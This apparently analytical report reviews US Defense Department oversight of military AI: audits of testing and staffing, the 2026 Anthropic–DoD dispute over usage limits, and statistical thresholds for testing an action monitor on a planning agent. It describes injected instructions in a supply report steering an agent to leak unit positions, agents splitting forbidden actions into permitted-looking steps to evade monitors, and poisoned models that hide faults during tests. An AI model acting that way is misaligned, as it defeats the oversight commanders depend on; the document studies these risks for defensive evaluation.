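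Ten answers are enough to show that a problem exists, because in at least three projects the official who answered for the system did not know whether anyone would monitor it. GAO ran the survey from June to August 2025, about a year before the report and before the January 2026 strategy changed the meaning of Responsible AI, so the same officials might answer differently now.

### The offices responsible

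DoD authorised ten posts for its Responsible AI Division in 2023, including one for an AI ethicist. In February 2026 only three were filled, or one person for every 126 AI projects, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. DoD leaves most of the implementation to the services and agencies, so the division was never meant to test each project itself. But officials in the survey told GAO that better access to people who know the guidelines would help them.

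The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials attributed this to competing work, including a toolkit for generative AI. During that period, four parts of DoD had problems they thought collaboration could have eased. The Air Force, for example, had trouble getting information about other organisations' practices while it built its own oversight structure, according to Bot Mutiny. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 lines of effort in the 2022 implementation plan were unfinished.

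GAO recommended that DoD define the council's roles, responsibilities and meeting frequency, and that it address the division's staffing needs. DoD agreed to both by email. It had not acted by 22 October, but the report had been out for only eight days. GAO had earlier asked DoD for a timeline for defining and identifying its AI workforce, and DoD partly agreed. In August 2024, DoD planned to finish coding the work roles by September 2026, but GAO had received no further information by September 2025. GAO now suggests that Congress consider ordering DoD to carry out the earlier GAO recommendations.

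The recommended council charter and seven more staff need not delay any system, and might speed some up by giving program offices somebody to ask. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". That is a reason to avoid long reviews, but a weak reason not to carry out these recommendations.

#### The Inspector General's evaluation

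Some of the confusion goes back to 2022, when DoD merged four organisations to create the CDAO, its AI policy office. The Deputy Secretary wanted a directive by June of that year setting out the new office's authority. The directive was still a draft two years later, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024). More than 60 official documents still assigned duties to the four old organisations, and the drafts would have cancelled or absorbed only six of those documents. CDAO officials and the department's information technology office also disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant, and therefore about who was responsible for it.

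The CDAO rejected part of this criticism, saying it was already carrying out its AI strategy under written guidance. The DoD Inspector General closed one of its two recommendations when the CDAO supplied the final version of that guidance. The guidance also satisfied an earlier GAO recommendation for regular reviews of the strategy. Both auditors had asked for a document or a process, so DoD could satisfy them without testing anything. The Inspector General's other recommendation stayed open until DoD issued the directive and a companion instruction. GAO's October review cites the directive as in force.

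The Inspector General had planned to assess how the CDAO acquired and developed AI products, which could have brought the evaluation much closer to the controls. The office dropped that part to concentrate on the unfinished policies, and said it would consider a later evaluation. On 29 June 2026, the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2026) gave notice of a "follow-up evaluation on artificial intelligence recommendations". The title suggests that this evaluation will check whether DoD acted on earlier advice, rather than carry out the dropped assessment of AI products.

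### Contracts and late testers

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026) examined 13 AI acquisitions at four federal agencies and analysed 44 contracts and agreements. Four of the acquisitions were DoD's: the Maven targeting software, an Air Force chatbot called NIPRGPT, a targeting aid for the Army's XM-30 combat vehicle, and Project Linchpin, which provides the Army with AI infrastructure and testing services.

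DoD first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. Officials then found they could not hold suppliers to their weekly deliverables. They have since added more specific terms and now plan to include measures of model performance in follow-on contracts. They also awarded small contracts to several suppliers to test the products before making a larger commitment. These changes are sensible, but GAO describes them as ways to get better models. A contract can include measures of a model's accuracy without mentioning the controls around it.

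The case most like the planning agent comes from the Federal Emergency Management Agency, a civilian agency that bought generative AI to help local communities write plans for reducing disaster damage. To meet its deadlines, the agency used an existing contract that limited the AI terms it could add, so it could not require the supplier to test the tool after the award. A headquarters that buys its planning agent through an existing contract could likewise be unable to require testing when the supplier changes the language model.

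Officials at all the agencies GAO interviewed had trouble choosing test methods, and NIST, the US standards agency, told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests do not yet exist. DoD's policies also did not require officials to collect lessons from AI purchases. If a program office discovered that a popular filter missed a certain kind of order, it did not have to record the problem for the next buyer under those policies. DoD agreed to change this.

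#### When testers join a program

Testers need a say in the contract before it is signed, or they may not get the access that a control test requires. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025) reviewed eight weapons programs and found that officials in nearly half had written the acquisition strategy without asking testers for input. Some programs formed their test teams only afterwards. Air Force testers said they had sometimes had to negotiate for an extra year to get data and models from a contractor.

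Navy testers attributed the delay to acquisition rules that give program managers little incentive to call testers early. They said many managers postpone testing while they work on other problems. A manager whose monitor is performing badly has the same reason to postpone testing.

The eight programs included a trainer jet and an aircraft carrier, so they are only indirect evidence about AI. The policies GAO reviewed were also better for the software pathway, which the planning agent would probably use, than for the pathways that account for most weapons spending. On the software pathway, DoD already expects testers to help with the acquisition strategy and to test repeatedly during development. GAO assessed only binding policies, because programs can ignore guidance, so its findings are harsher than Lugo and Davis's ratings, which also counted advisory documents.

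GAO made 13 recommendations, mostly to require early involvement of testers, repeated testing and regular feedback from users. DoD agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one, that the Navy require formal agreements on user feedback. The Air Force accepted all three recommendations addressed to it, but responded to two by citing a policy that GAO had already found insufficient. DoD also complained that GAO had unfairly blamed testing for delays in its draft report, and GAO clarified that the causes included technical problems that programs discovered late.

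### Cuts to the operational test office

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut staff and to stop any work that the law did not require or that duplicated other work. He expected to save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published in June, gives the number of authorised civilian posts before and after the order:

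| Posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air, naval, land and space warfare | 62 | 17 | 28 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Breaking Defense reports a higher starting figure of 126 posts, 106 of them filled, and the same low of 30. According to GAO, the office had regained some posts by January 2026 but was still half its former size.

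DOT&E also shortened its list of programs under oversight, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. DoD had cancelled or merged some of the removed programs, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed oversight. Even so, the number of programs per warfare post rose from about four before the cuts to about ten just after them, then fell to about six in January 2026, if the list stayed at 173.

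The remaining staff told GAO that they had received more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They saw a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls", though this was a prediction by people who had just lost most of their colleagues, not a count of faults. A two-month stoppage on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data. GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the official performing the director's duties wrote that the office had continued its mission of ensuring adequate testing.

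The prediction is plausible for AI controls. DOT&E can refuse a test plan that never makes the agent misbehave, but only if its staff notice the omission. An officer covering six programs with no background in language models could easily miss it. Staff also worried that the services might choose the middle tier of acquisition, a fast route for new weapons, to avoid some tests.

### The CNAS proposals

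In *Safe and Effective* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, studied the testing of AI and autonomous systems from design to use by operators. Its recommendations address many of the weaknesses that the auditors found.

CNAS wants program offices to place operators alongside developers early, and to keep revising performance measures with testers and operators as plans for using the system change. A technical score may not predict how well a system performs in the field. A team testing the planning agent's filter might first count blocked texts and later count the convoys the filter delayed.

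It proposes that DoD give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools so that each program does not have to build its own. Shared tools would make repeated control tests cheaper. But if the simulated enemy never tries a certain attack, every program could miss the same weaknesses.

CNAS also proposes requiring contracts to identify which parts of a system use AI techniques that are hard to assure, so that testers do not encounter "hidden AI". DoD would identify difficult systems by their characteristics instead of relying on suppliers to report them, and those programs could then get extra resources as well as extra oversight. The extra resources would give program offices some reason to cooperate.

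The proposal most relevant to controls is that policy offices and engineers should turn the Responsible AI principles into measures that testers can assess. One measure for the "governable" principle might be the number of orders the planning agent sends after an officer gives the shutdown command. CNAS leaves the choice of measures to specialists in each kind of system.

CNAS recommends that DoD's safety rules reflect the different risk to human life when a vehicle has no crew, and argues that this could make testing more efficient. That is reasonable for a drone over an empty range, but testers still have to consider everyone nearby. In 2025, an uncrewed boat capsized a support boat and put the support boat's captain in the water.

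### The question the auditors did not ask

The audits agree on several points. Maven's officials and four of the ten officials in the October survey described requirements that left out something important. Air Force staff complained about access to suppliers' models in both the December and October reviews. This agreement makes the findings somewhat more credible, because the auditors studied different programs and used contracts and policies as well as interviews. However, the findings are not fully independent, since GAO carried out four of the five audits and relied heavily on what officials told it.

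An auditor could confirm all of these findings without knowing whether any filter works. To find out, the auditor would have to ask each program for a list of its controls and, for each one, when somebody last tested it, on which software version, how many planted failures it caught and how many harmless actions it blocked. GAO staff read 44 contracts and agreements for the April review, so collecting these records for ten projects should be manageable.

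DoD may already have good records of this kind, particularly for classified weapons, and would have sound reasons not to publish them. An enemy who knew which orders a monitor missed could exploit that knowledge. GAO could still publish how many of the ten projects had any test record for each control, and give Congress the detection rates in a classified annex.

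## The 2026 dispute over who sets a model's safeguards

In 2026 a disagreement between Anthropic and DoD over who decides an AI model's limits became public. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out two uses of its language model, Claude, while DoD wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. The dispute went to two federal courts, which reached opposite conclusions under different laws.

### The January 2026 strategy

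Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out DoD's position on 9 January 2026 in a memorandum that the Department of War (2026) issued as *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. Four of its orders affect controls:

- The CDAO must arrange with suppliers to deploy the latest models within 30 days of public release, and this becomes a primary criterion for buying models.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive requirements that are not in statute.
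- Every DoD contract for AI services must include standard "any lawful use" language within 180 days, which meant by 8 July.
- DoD must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".

Those 30 days have to cover security checks, any tests of the existing filters and monitors with the new model, and fixes for any problems the testers find. Suppliers could give testers more time by handing over models before public release, which the memorandum permits but does not require.

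Hegseth also ordered DoD to eliminate "blockers", in a sentence that lists testing and certification alongside contracting, hiring and data sharing. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he counts testing itself among the obstacles. The grammar also allows a milder reading, that DoD should remove whatever slows its testers down.

The board could matter more than the deadline because DoD's directives, instructions and manuals are policy, which the board could apparently waive where no statute requires the same thing. That would include the testing rules in Manual 5000.101 and the duty in Directive 3000.09 to retest critical safety features. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering sets up the board and also oversees policy on developmental testing, so the same official is responsible for making test rules and for waiving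 them. The memorandum does not require the board to publish its waivers or record what evidence a program went without.

#### The case for speed

Hegseth treats military AI as a race in which the side that fields a model first also learns from it first. He wants DoD to collect operators' feedback within days and push out updates faster than an enemy can adapt. Newer models may also be safer. In UK AISI's tests, an expert took far longer to jailbreak one model than another released six months earlier.

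Delay also reduces productivity in ordinary work. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes an official who said they could do as much in 20 minutes with Claude at home as in four hours on government systems. This is one anonymous person's estimate, but even a much smaller gain would save many hours across DoD's three million staff.

The argument is convincing for drafting emails, where a mistake does little harm and the user can correct it. It is weaker for the planning agent, because a mistake that sends a convoy into a minefield can't be undone. The strategy sets the same 30-day target for both. It also requires metrics for deployment speed, usage and effect on missions, but none for how often a control works, so a program manager who skips a control test will probably look better in the monthly reports.

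### Memorandum 11

President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026. It applies to DoD, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies, and replaces a memorandum from the Biden administration. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the new memorandum as a shift from prioritising cautious governance to prioritising speed of adoption.

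The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires agencies to assure that all the AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Robustness includes performance outside the intended operating conditions. Controllability means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action, so the planning agent would need something like its monitor and shutdown command.

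However, a system designed to be controllable can still fail to stop. The memorandum requires testing, evaluation, validation and verification to assure confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability. That list omits robustness, steerability and controllability, so an agency could meet the literal testing requirement without ever trying the shutdown command.

The same paragraph requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or make material changes to it without the government's knowledge and approval. The wording leaves unclear whether government approval would permit all of these actions or only material changes. Suppose the planning agent's supplier runs the output filter on its own servers. A filter that blocks an order arguably prevents use, so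 it may be forbidden if approval covers only material changes. If approval covers all of the actions, DoD can agree to the filter and keep it.

The memorandum gave DoD until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09. DoD and the intelligence agencies had until 3 October to submit standard TEVV methods to two White House officials, who review them before any publication. Those methods could supply the measures that DoD's guidebooks leave to each program. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the memorandum's policies. Agencies may grant exceptions of up to a year, including for test and evaluation.

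### Two contract limits

DoD began using Claude in 2024. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that in July 2025 DoD signed agreements for AI prototypes with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. That autumn, DoD and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a platform that gives DoD staff access to commercial models. DoD told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

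On 24 February 2026, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets DoD exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He might instead declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

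Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, his chief negotiator, Under Secretary for Research and Engineering Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here". They did not reach an agreement.

#### OpenAI and the other suppliers

*Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with DoD within hours of the action against Anthropic. Amodei reportedly told his staff that the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater". His company competes with OpenAI and had just lost the business, and he did not publish a test of the safety layer.

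The wording of an OpenAI contract was also disputed. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a document, released under a freedom of information lawsuit, that calls for a model with "minimal refusal rates". Another document, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to that version. OpenAI says the released text was an early draft and that DoD removed the phrase when OpenAI objected. A government lawyer confirmed that the released document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation a few hours later. *美国防部被曝要求OpenAI提供特别版AI，对军事指令“拒绝率最低”* (凤凰网, 2026) quotes a later DoD statement that the phrase is not in any current contract with OpenAI.

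Even by OpenAI's account, DoD asked for the clause. It is badly written as a requirement, because a model that never refuses anything, even a request for help with an unlawful order, would satisfy it. A better clause would set a maximum refusal rate for lawful requests and a minimum refusal rate for unlawful ones, and specify the test sets for both.

DoD expanded to eight vendors on its classified networks in May 2026. Michael told reporters that by September it had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, and that the Maven targeting software had switched months earlier. He said that DoD's mistake, apart from the dispute, had been to depend on a single model. He also said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. These user reports don't show how well the controls around Maven work with the replacement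 models.

#### The courts

DoD had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism and that the designation under the first law was baseless.

The federal appeals court in Washington decided the other case on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority held that DoD had "ample support" for finding that Claude's continued use in DoD information systems was a national security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). DoD can therefore keep Claude out of those systems despite the California ruling. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights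 Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### The department's argument

The law and DoD's own policy already limit what the military may do with AI, and the officials who apply those limits answer to the President, Congress and the courts, while a software company's managers do not. If every supplier added its own restrictions, an officer working with three models would have three sets of rules to follow. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche wrote in a post that MeriTalk quoted that operational control belongs to the President and DoD, "not a tech company".

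Directive 3000.09 allows senior officials to approve an autonomous weapon once they have verified its design and tests. Anthropic's term would have kept Claude out of lethal autonomous weapons regardless of the test results, so Anthropic's judgement would have replaced that of the officials the directive makes responsible.

Timing is another problem. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told DoD at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the company's limits. A crew with a minute to respond to an incoming missile could not wait for that call. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from a think tank that supports the administration, objects to the operational uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. But Lin found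 no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond these restrictions.

The argument is weaker on reliability. A commander can have the legal right to use a model for a task it does badly. Directive 3000.09 requires tests that should catch this in a weapon, but it is DoD policy, so DoD can rewrite or waive it. "Any lawful use" also doesn't set an acceptable failure rate for testers to check.

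### The company's argument

Anthropic accepted that DoD, not a private company, makes military decisions, but it objected to using Claude for work it believed the model could not yet do. Amodei wrote to DoD that Claude could not carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. He based this on how Anthropic had trained and tested the model, and said the proposed limits came from knowledge of its "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes".

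An aircraft manufacturer does something similar when it sets a maximum g-force. An air force that owns the jet may lawfully exceed that limit, but the limit reflects what the manufacturer knows about the wings. A developer that has watched its model fail in thousands of tests may likewise know of weaknesses that a buyer would take months to find.

The limit on surveillance is only partly about reliability. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, a fault that testers could measure. But the company also argued that AI enables new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A more accurate model would make that problem worse. Better test results could therefore justify dropping the limit on autonomous warfare but could not settle the disagreement about surveillance.

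For a buyer, the main weakness in Anthropic's argument is that it lacks numbers. The court's summary of the emails includes neither a failure rate for Claude in any military task nor a DoD test that contradicted Amodei. The two sides could have agreed on a simulated trial and an error rate at which the limit on autonomous warfare would end, but they argued over who had the authority to decide.

### The legal criticism

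The law at issue in the California case defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage a system or secretly subvert it. Lin held that a company that openly insists on contract terms does not fit this definition, and that DoD could have stopped buying from it. She also found that DoD had not explained why milder measures would not work. DoD's rules assign the risk assessment to the Under Secretary for Intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract.

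DoD's technical reasons changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. Anthropic then submitted evidence, which DoD did not rebut, that it cannot access, alter or shut down a model on DoD's systems. After that, DoD argued that the company might supply a "poisoned" new version.

Poisoning is a reasonable concern with any supplier's model, because a model with a hidden fault could pass its tests, especially if it detects that it is being tested. DoD conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its only reason for singling out Anthropic was that it no longer trusted the company.

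Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in the appeals court, had been similarly sceptical at the May hearing. She saw no "evidence of maliciousness" by Anthropic, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein and a group of 149 former judges filed briefs supporting the company. The majority gave more weight to the Defense Secretary's responsibility for balancing the risks of a new technology. The court had earlier been reluctant to manage how DoD obtains AI during a war.

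The technology trade group CCIA, which backed Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk. This uncertainty could make control testing harder. Testers need suppliers to tell them where a model is likely to fail, and a supplier that saw Anthropic lose its military business may be more careful about putting those weaknesses in writing.

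### Contract terms, trained refusals and filters

The California court separated Anthropic's "guardrails" into training, safeguards that run alongside the model, and a usage policy that customers agree to follow. Much of the public argument did not distinguish between them. The two disputed limits were in the usage policy. They were contract terms, which can't block an output, so they were not guardrails in the technical sense.

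| Safeguard | Who may change it | Who can test it | Does removal trigger a new test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract term | DoD and the supplier, by agreement | Nobody can test it as software; DoD can audit its own use | No, because the software stays the same |
| Trained refusal | The supplier, by training a new model | DoD and its cloud providers, by sending requests | Yes for Claude, but the test may not count refusals |
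| Filter run by the supplier | The supplier, often without changing the model | Anyone who can compare the text before and after filtering | Not under a rule that covers only new models |

Anthropic could not see how DoD used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits in its contract. If a unit had broken one of them, the company would probably have found out from the press. The limits could still have worked, since DoD's lawyers and program offices usually follow contracts, but confirming compliance would have required an audit of DoD's records.

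Deleting a contract term does not change the model, so a rule that requires testing only when software changes would not require a test. But the deletion permits uses that earlier tests may not have covered. If DoD then built the model into an autonomous weapon, Directive 3000.09 would require tests and usually two senior reviews. The directive covers only weapons, so it would not require these for a surveillance tool.

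The court's description is more reassuring about trained refusals. Anthropic cannot patch Claude like ordinary software and has to train a complete replacement. Before operational use, DoD and outside cloud providers test each new model with realistic prompts and compare its behaviour with baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not supervise these evaluations. This description comes from an Anthropic executive, but DoD also relied on it in court.

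An evaluation of this kind could show that a new model refuses less often, but whether the evaluators reported that as a fault would depend on what DoD asked for. If the contract calls for few refusals, a model that has stopped refusing unlawful orders could look like an improvement.

The commercial version of Claude also has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has only a limited monitor that records a risk score for each prompt. The monitor cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. DoD could test it by sending planted requests and checking whether the harmful ones score higher. DoD would also need someone to read the scores while the model is in use, because the monitor does not alert anyone.

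An incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, shows why government users may want looser safeguards. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's requests, and Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to allow uses that suited the agency's work. The court did not specify whether training or a filter caused the refusals. A buyer who requests such a change should find out which kind of control is involved, because removing a filter may leave the model's version number unchanged, and testers who look only for new versions would miss the removal.

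## Turning evidence into an acceptance decision

A buyer with test results for the planning agent's monitor still has to decide whether the results are good enough. An assurance case sets out the reasoning for that decision. It consists of claims that must be true for the system to be acceptable, evidence that testers have observed, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claims.

Suppose the claim is that the monitor will catch at least 95 per cent of forbidden actions at this headquarters, and the evidence is a log of 60 planted violations that it caught. The tester still needs an argument for why violations that engineers wrote in a laboratory are a good guide to the ones the agent will commit next year. Richard and colleagues consider the argument the weakest part for AI agents, because a fielded agent differs from the tested one in ways that established methods assume it does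 not.

Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked in the CDAO, proposed an assurance process for DoD in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. The top-level claim for every system is that, within its defined scope, it will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks. The program breaks this into smaller claims, plans how to support them and presents the finished case to the people who must accept it. The framework doesn't specify levels of performance and risk, so a buyer who follows it still has to set those levels for each program.

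*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that the top-level claim specify the software versions, tools, tasks, operating conditions and acceptable risk. Without these limits, a supplier could use a test of last year's agent to support a claim about this year's.

### A case for an action monitor

Suppose a supplier offers the headquarters a new monitor for its planning agent. The hazard is that the agent takes an action outside its permissions that could cost lives. For example, an enemy might plant instructions in a supply report that lead the agent to send unit positions to an outside address. The monitor must catch such an action before it takes effect, so it holds each action until it has checked it. If the monitor raises an alarm, the action stays blocked until an officer releases it.

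The agent takes 200,000 actions a year, or about 548 a day. If an officer needs ten minutes to review an alarm and the headquarters can spare an hour a day, it can review six false alarms a day, slightly more than 1 per cent of actions. The limit for the false alarm rate is therefore 1 per cent. A check that takes half a second would add less than five minutes of delay a day.

The monitor could also crash or lose its connection. If the agent carried on, the hazard would return, but if it stopped work altogether, a brigade might run out of fuel. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent keep drafting plans while staff send the orders by hand.

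The assurance case then needs five smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What the argument assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor catches enough forbidden actions | Planted violations | The agent's real violations resemble the planted ones |
| It rarely blocks permitted actions | Ordinary work | The work in the trial matches the work in service |
| A blocked action has no effect | Trials of the whole system | The test system matches the fielded one |
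| The agent sends nothing while the monitor is down | Forced outages | Real outages resemble the forced ones |
| Officers do not release harmful actions | Trials with officers on shift | Officers behave in service as they do in a trial |

The assumptions behind a test deserve as much scrutiny as its results. For instance, the UK's *JSP 936 Part 1* (2024) requires teams to analyse, understand and mitigate any differences between the test system and the operational one.

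A well-presented assurance case can still be weak. Powell and Oswald (2024), writing about UK national security, warn that assurance can turn into rubber-stamping if the buyer does not examine it closely. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes a workshop that raised the related problem of finding objective criteria that would lead different auditors to the same verdict on a case. Setting numerical pass marks before the tests would help with both problems.

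### Deriving the threshold

If one in 10,000 of the agent's actions is harmful, it will attempt 20 harmful actions a year. If the commander will tolerate one of them getting past the monitor in an average year, the monitor can miss at most one in 20, or 5 per cent.

This kind of average is unsuitable for some harms. According to *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, a small expected value never makes a prohibited or irreversible harm acceptable. If the headquarters cannot accept the agent sending even one order to fire, it should not give the agent access to software that can send one.

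Testers then need enough violations that a monitor with a miss rate of exactly 5 per cent would pass less than one time in twenty. The probability that such a monitor catches all n violations is 0.95ⁿ, which first falls below 0.05 when n is 59. If the test allows one miss, the probability of passing is 0.95ⁿ + n × 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹, which first falls below 0.05 when n is 93. *Binomial Distribution* (Collins, 2010), a US Army Research Laboratory report, gives the general method, which assumes identical and independent trials.

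All three tests below protect the buyer equally well, but the larger ones are fairer to a good monitor:

| Violations tested | Misses allowed | Chance that a monitor with a 1 per cent miss rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% |

In defence reliability testing, the customer and supplier agree the terms of a pass-or-fail test, according to the Applied R&M Manual for Defence Systems' *Reliability Demonstration Plans*. They should do so before the test starts. Suppose a team plans to test a monitor on 59 violations and accept it only if it misses none. After seeing one miss, the team extends the test to 93 violations and accepts the monitor if it misses no more. This gives a monitor with a 5 per cent miss rate a second way to pass, and raises its chance of passing from just under 5 per cent to about 7.5 per cent.

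The commander should also know that "one a year" is an average. With 20 harmful actions a year and a 5 per cent miss rate, two or more would get through in about 26 per cent of years. Reducing that to 5 per cent of years would require a miss rate of about 1.8 per cent, and to demonstrate that rate, testers would need to see the monitor catch about 165 violations without a miss.

Stricter limits require many more test violations. If the agent took ten times as many actions, or the commander would tolerate only one miss in ten years, the monitor could miss no more than 0.5 per cent of violations, and testers would need 598 violations without a miss. Public test sets are often too small for this. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model with a harm rate of one in 1,000 would have a 73 per cent chance of giving no harmful responses on a well-known set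 of 313 prompts.

A monitor that narrowly fails may still be usable. Two misses in 93 violations are consistent with a miss rate of up to 6.6 per cent, or about 1.3 harmful actions a year. If the headquarters limited the agent to 150,000 actions a year, the expected number of harmful actions would fall back to one. An official who wants to field the monitor without that limit can see how much risk that adds.

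### Independence and realism

The sample sizes are easy to calculate, but making the violations independent and realistic is much harder. Suppose engineers write 12 scenarios and reword each about five times to make 59 violations. If the monitor detects one version of a scenario, it will probably detect the others too.

A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of versions per scenario and ρ is the correlation between their results. With five versions and a correlation of 0.5, the 59 violations count as about 20 independent ones. If the control catches them all, the tests show with 95 per cent confidence only that its miss rate is below 14 per cent.

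*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) contains a real example of this choice. In a test of an automated evaluation method, none of 20 components produced a false result, which gave an upper limit of 13.9 per cent on the rate of false results. The researchers could also split the results by operating regime, which gave 54 counts with no false results and a limit of 5.4 per cent, the figure a supplier would be tempted to advertise. They used the 13.9 per cent limit because the 20 components were independent, and compared it with a tolerance of 20 per cent that they had set beforehand.

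For the monitor, testers should count scenarios and treat rewordings of the same scenario as extra detail. Several people should write the scenarios independently. Even then, the correlation between scenarios is partly a guess, because people who have read the same specification tend to think of the same violations.

A realistic test needs a realistic mix of violations as well as realistic individual violations. Suppose testers plant 100 violations. Ninety are simple, and the monitor misses one of them. In the other ten, the agent spreads a forbidden action over several steps that each look permitted, and the monitor misses two. The overall miss rate is 3 per cent. But if half the violations in service are multi-step, the expected miss rate is nearly 11 per cent (half of 1/90 plus half of 2/10).

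*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends re-weighting existing test results in this way to match the conditions a system will probably meet. The method is useful, but it needs a forecast of how often each kind of violation will occur, and an enemy who learns which kind works will change those frequencies.

### The order of tests

The tests that need the fewest resources should come first, so that a faulty monitor fails before it takes up officers' time. The hours in the third row are a matter of judgement, but the other numbers follow from the example's assumptions.

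| Stage | When it ends | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | After 93 violations and 1,000 permitted actions | At most one miss and four false alarms |
| Monitor in the system | After 200 planted failures (half with the monitor off) and 29 forced outages, or as soon as a blocked action takes effect | No blocked action takes effect, and the agent sends nothing during an outage |
| Adaptive testing by an independent team | After 200 hours, or when the team can repeat a bypass at will | No repeatable bypass |
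| Officers at real tempo | After 59 violations, or as soon as a harmful action takes effect | No harmful action takes effect |
| Limited fielding | After 30,000 actions, or as soon as a harmful action takes effect or officers find a seventh attempt at one | The trial reaches 30,000 actions |

To test the monitor alone, testers feed it saved records of actions. They should run all 93 violations even after a second miss, because the total number of misses shows how far the monitor falls short. Violations that engineers used to improve the monitor do not count towards the 93, so testers need new ones after a repair.

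**Monitor in the system.** This test checks whether an alarm prevents harm. Suppose that, with the monitor off, 40 of 100 planted failures lead to harm and other layers stop the rest. With the monitor on, only two lead to harm. Harm appears to have fallen by 95 per cent, but both rates are uncertain. *R-BED* recommends dividing the highest plausible rate of harm with the control by the lowest plausible rate without it. Here that is about 6 per cent divided by about 32 per cent, so the buyer can rely on a reduction of only about 80 per cent.

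Until testers have run the monitor and the filter on the same violations, the buyer should assume that the two together miss as many violations as the better one misses alone. This is the upper limit on their combined misses in the same framework.

The 29 outages show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the agent sends something in fewer than one outage in ten. This standard is looser than the monitor's, but outages should be rare and very few of the agent's actions are harmful.

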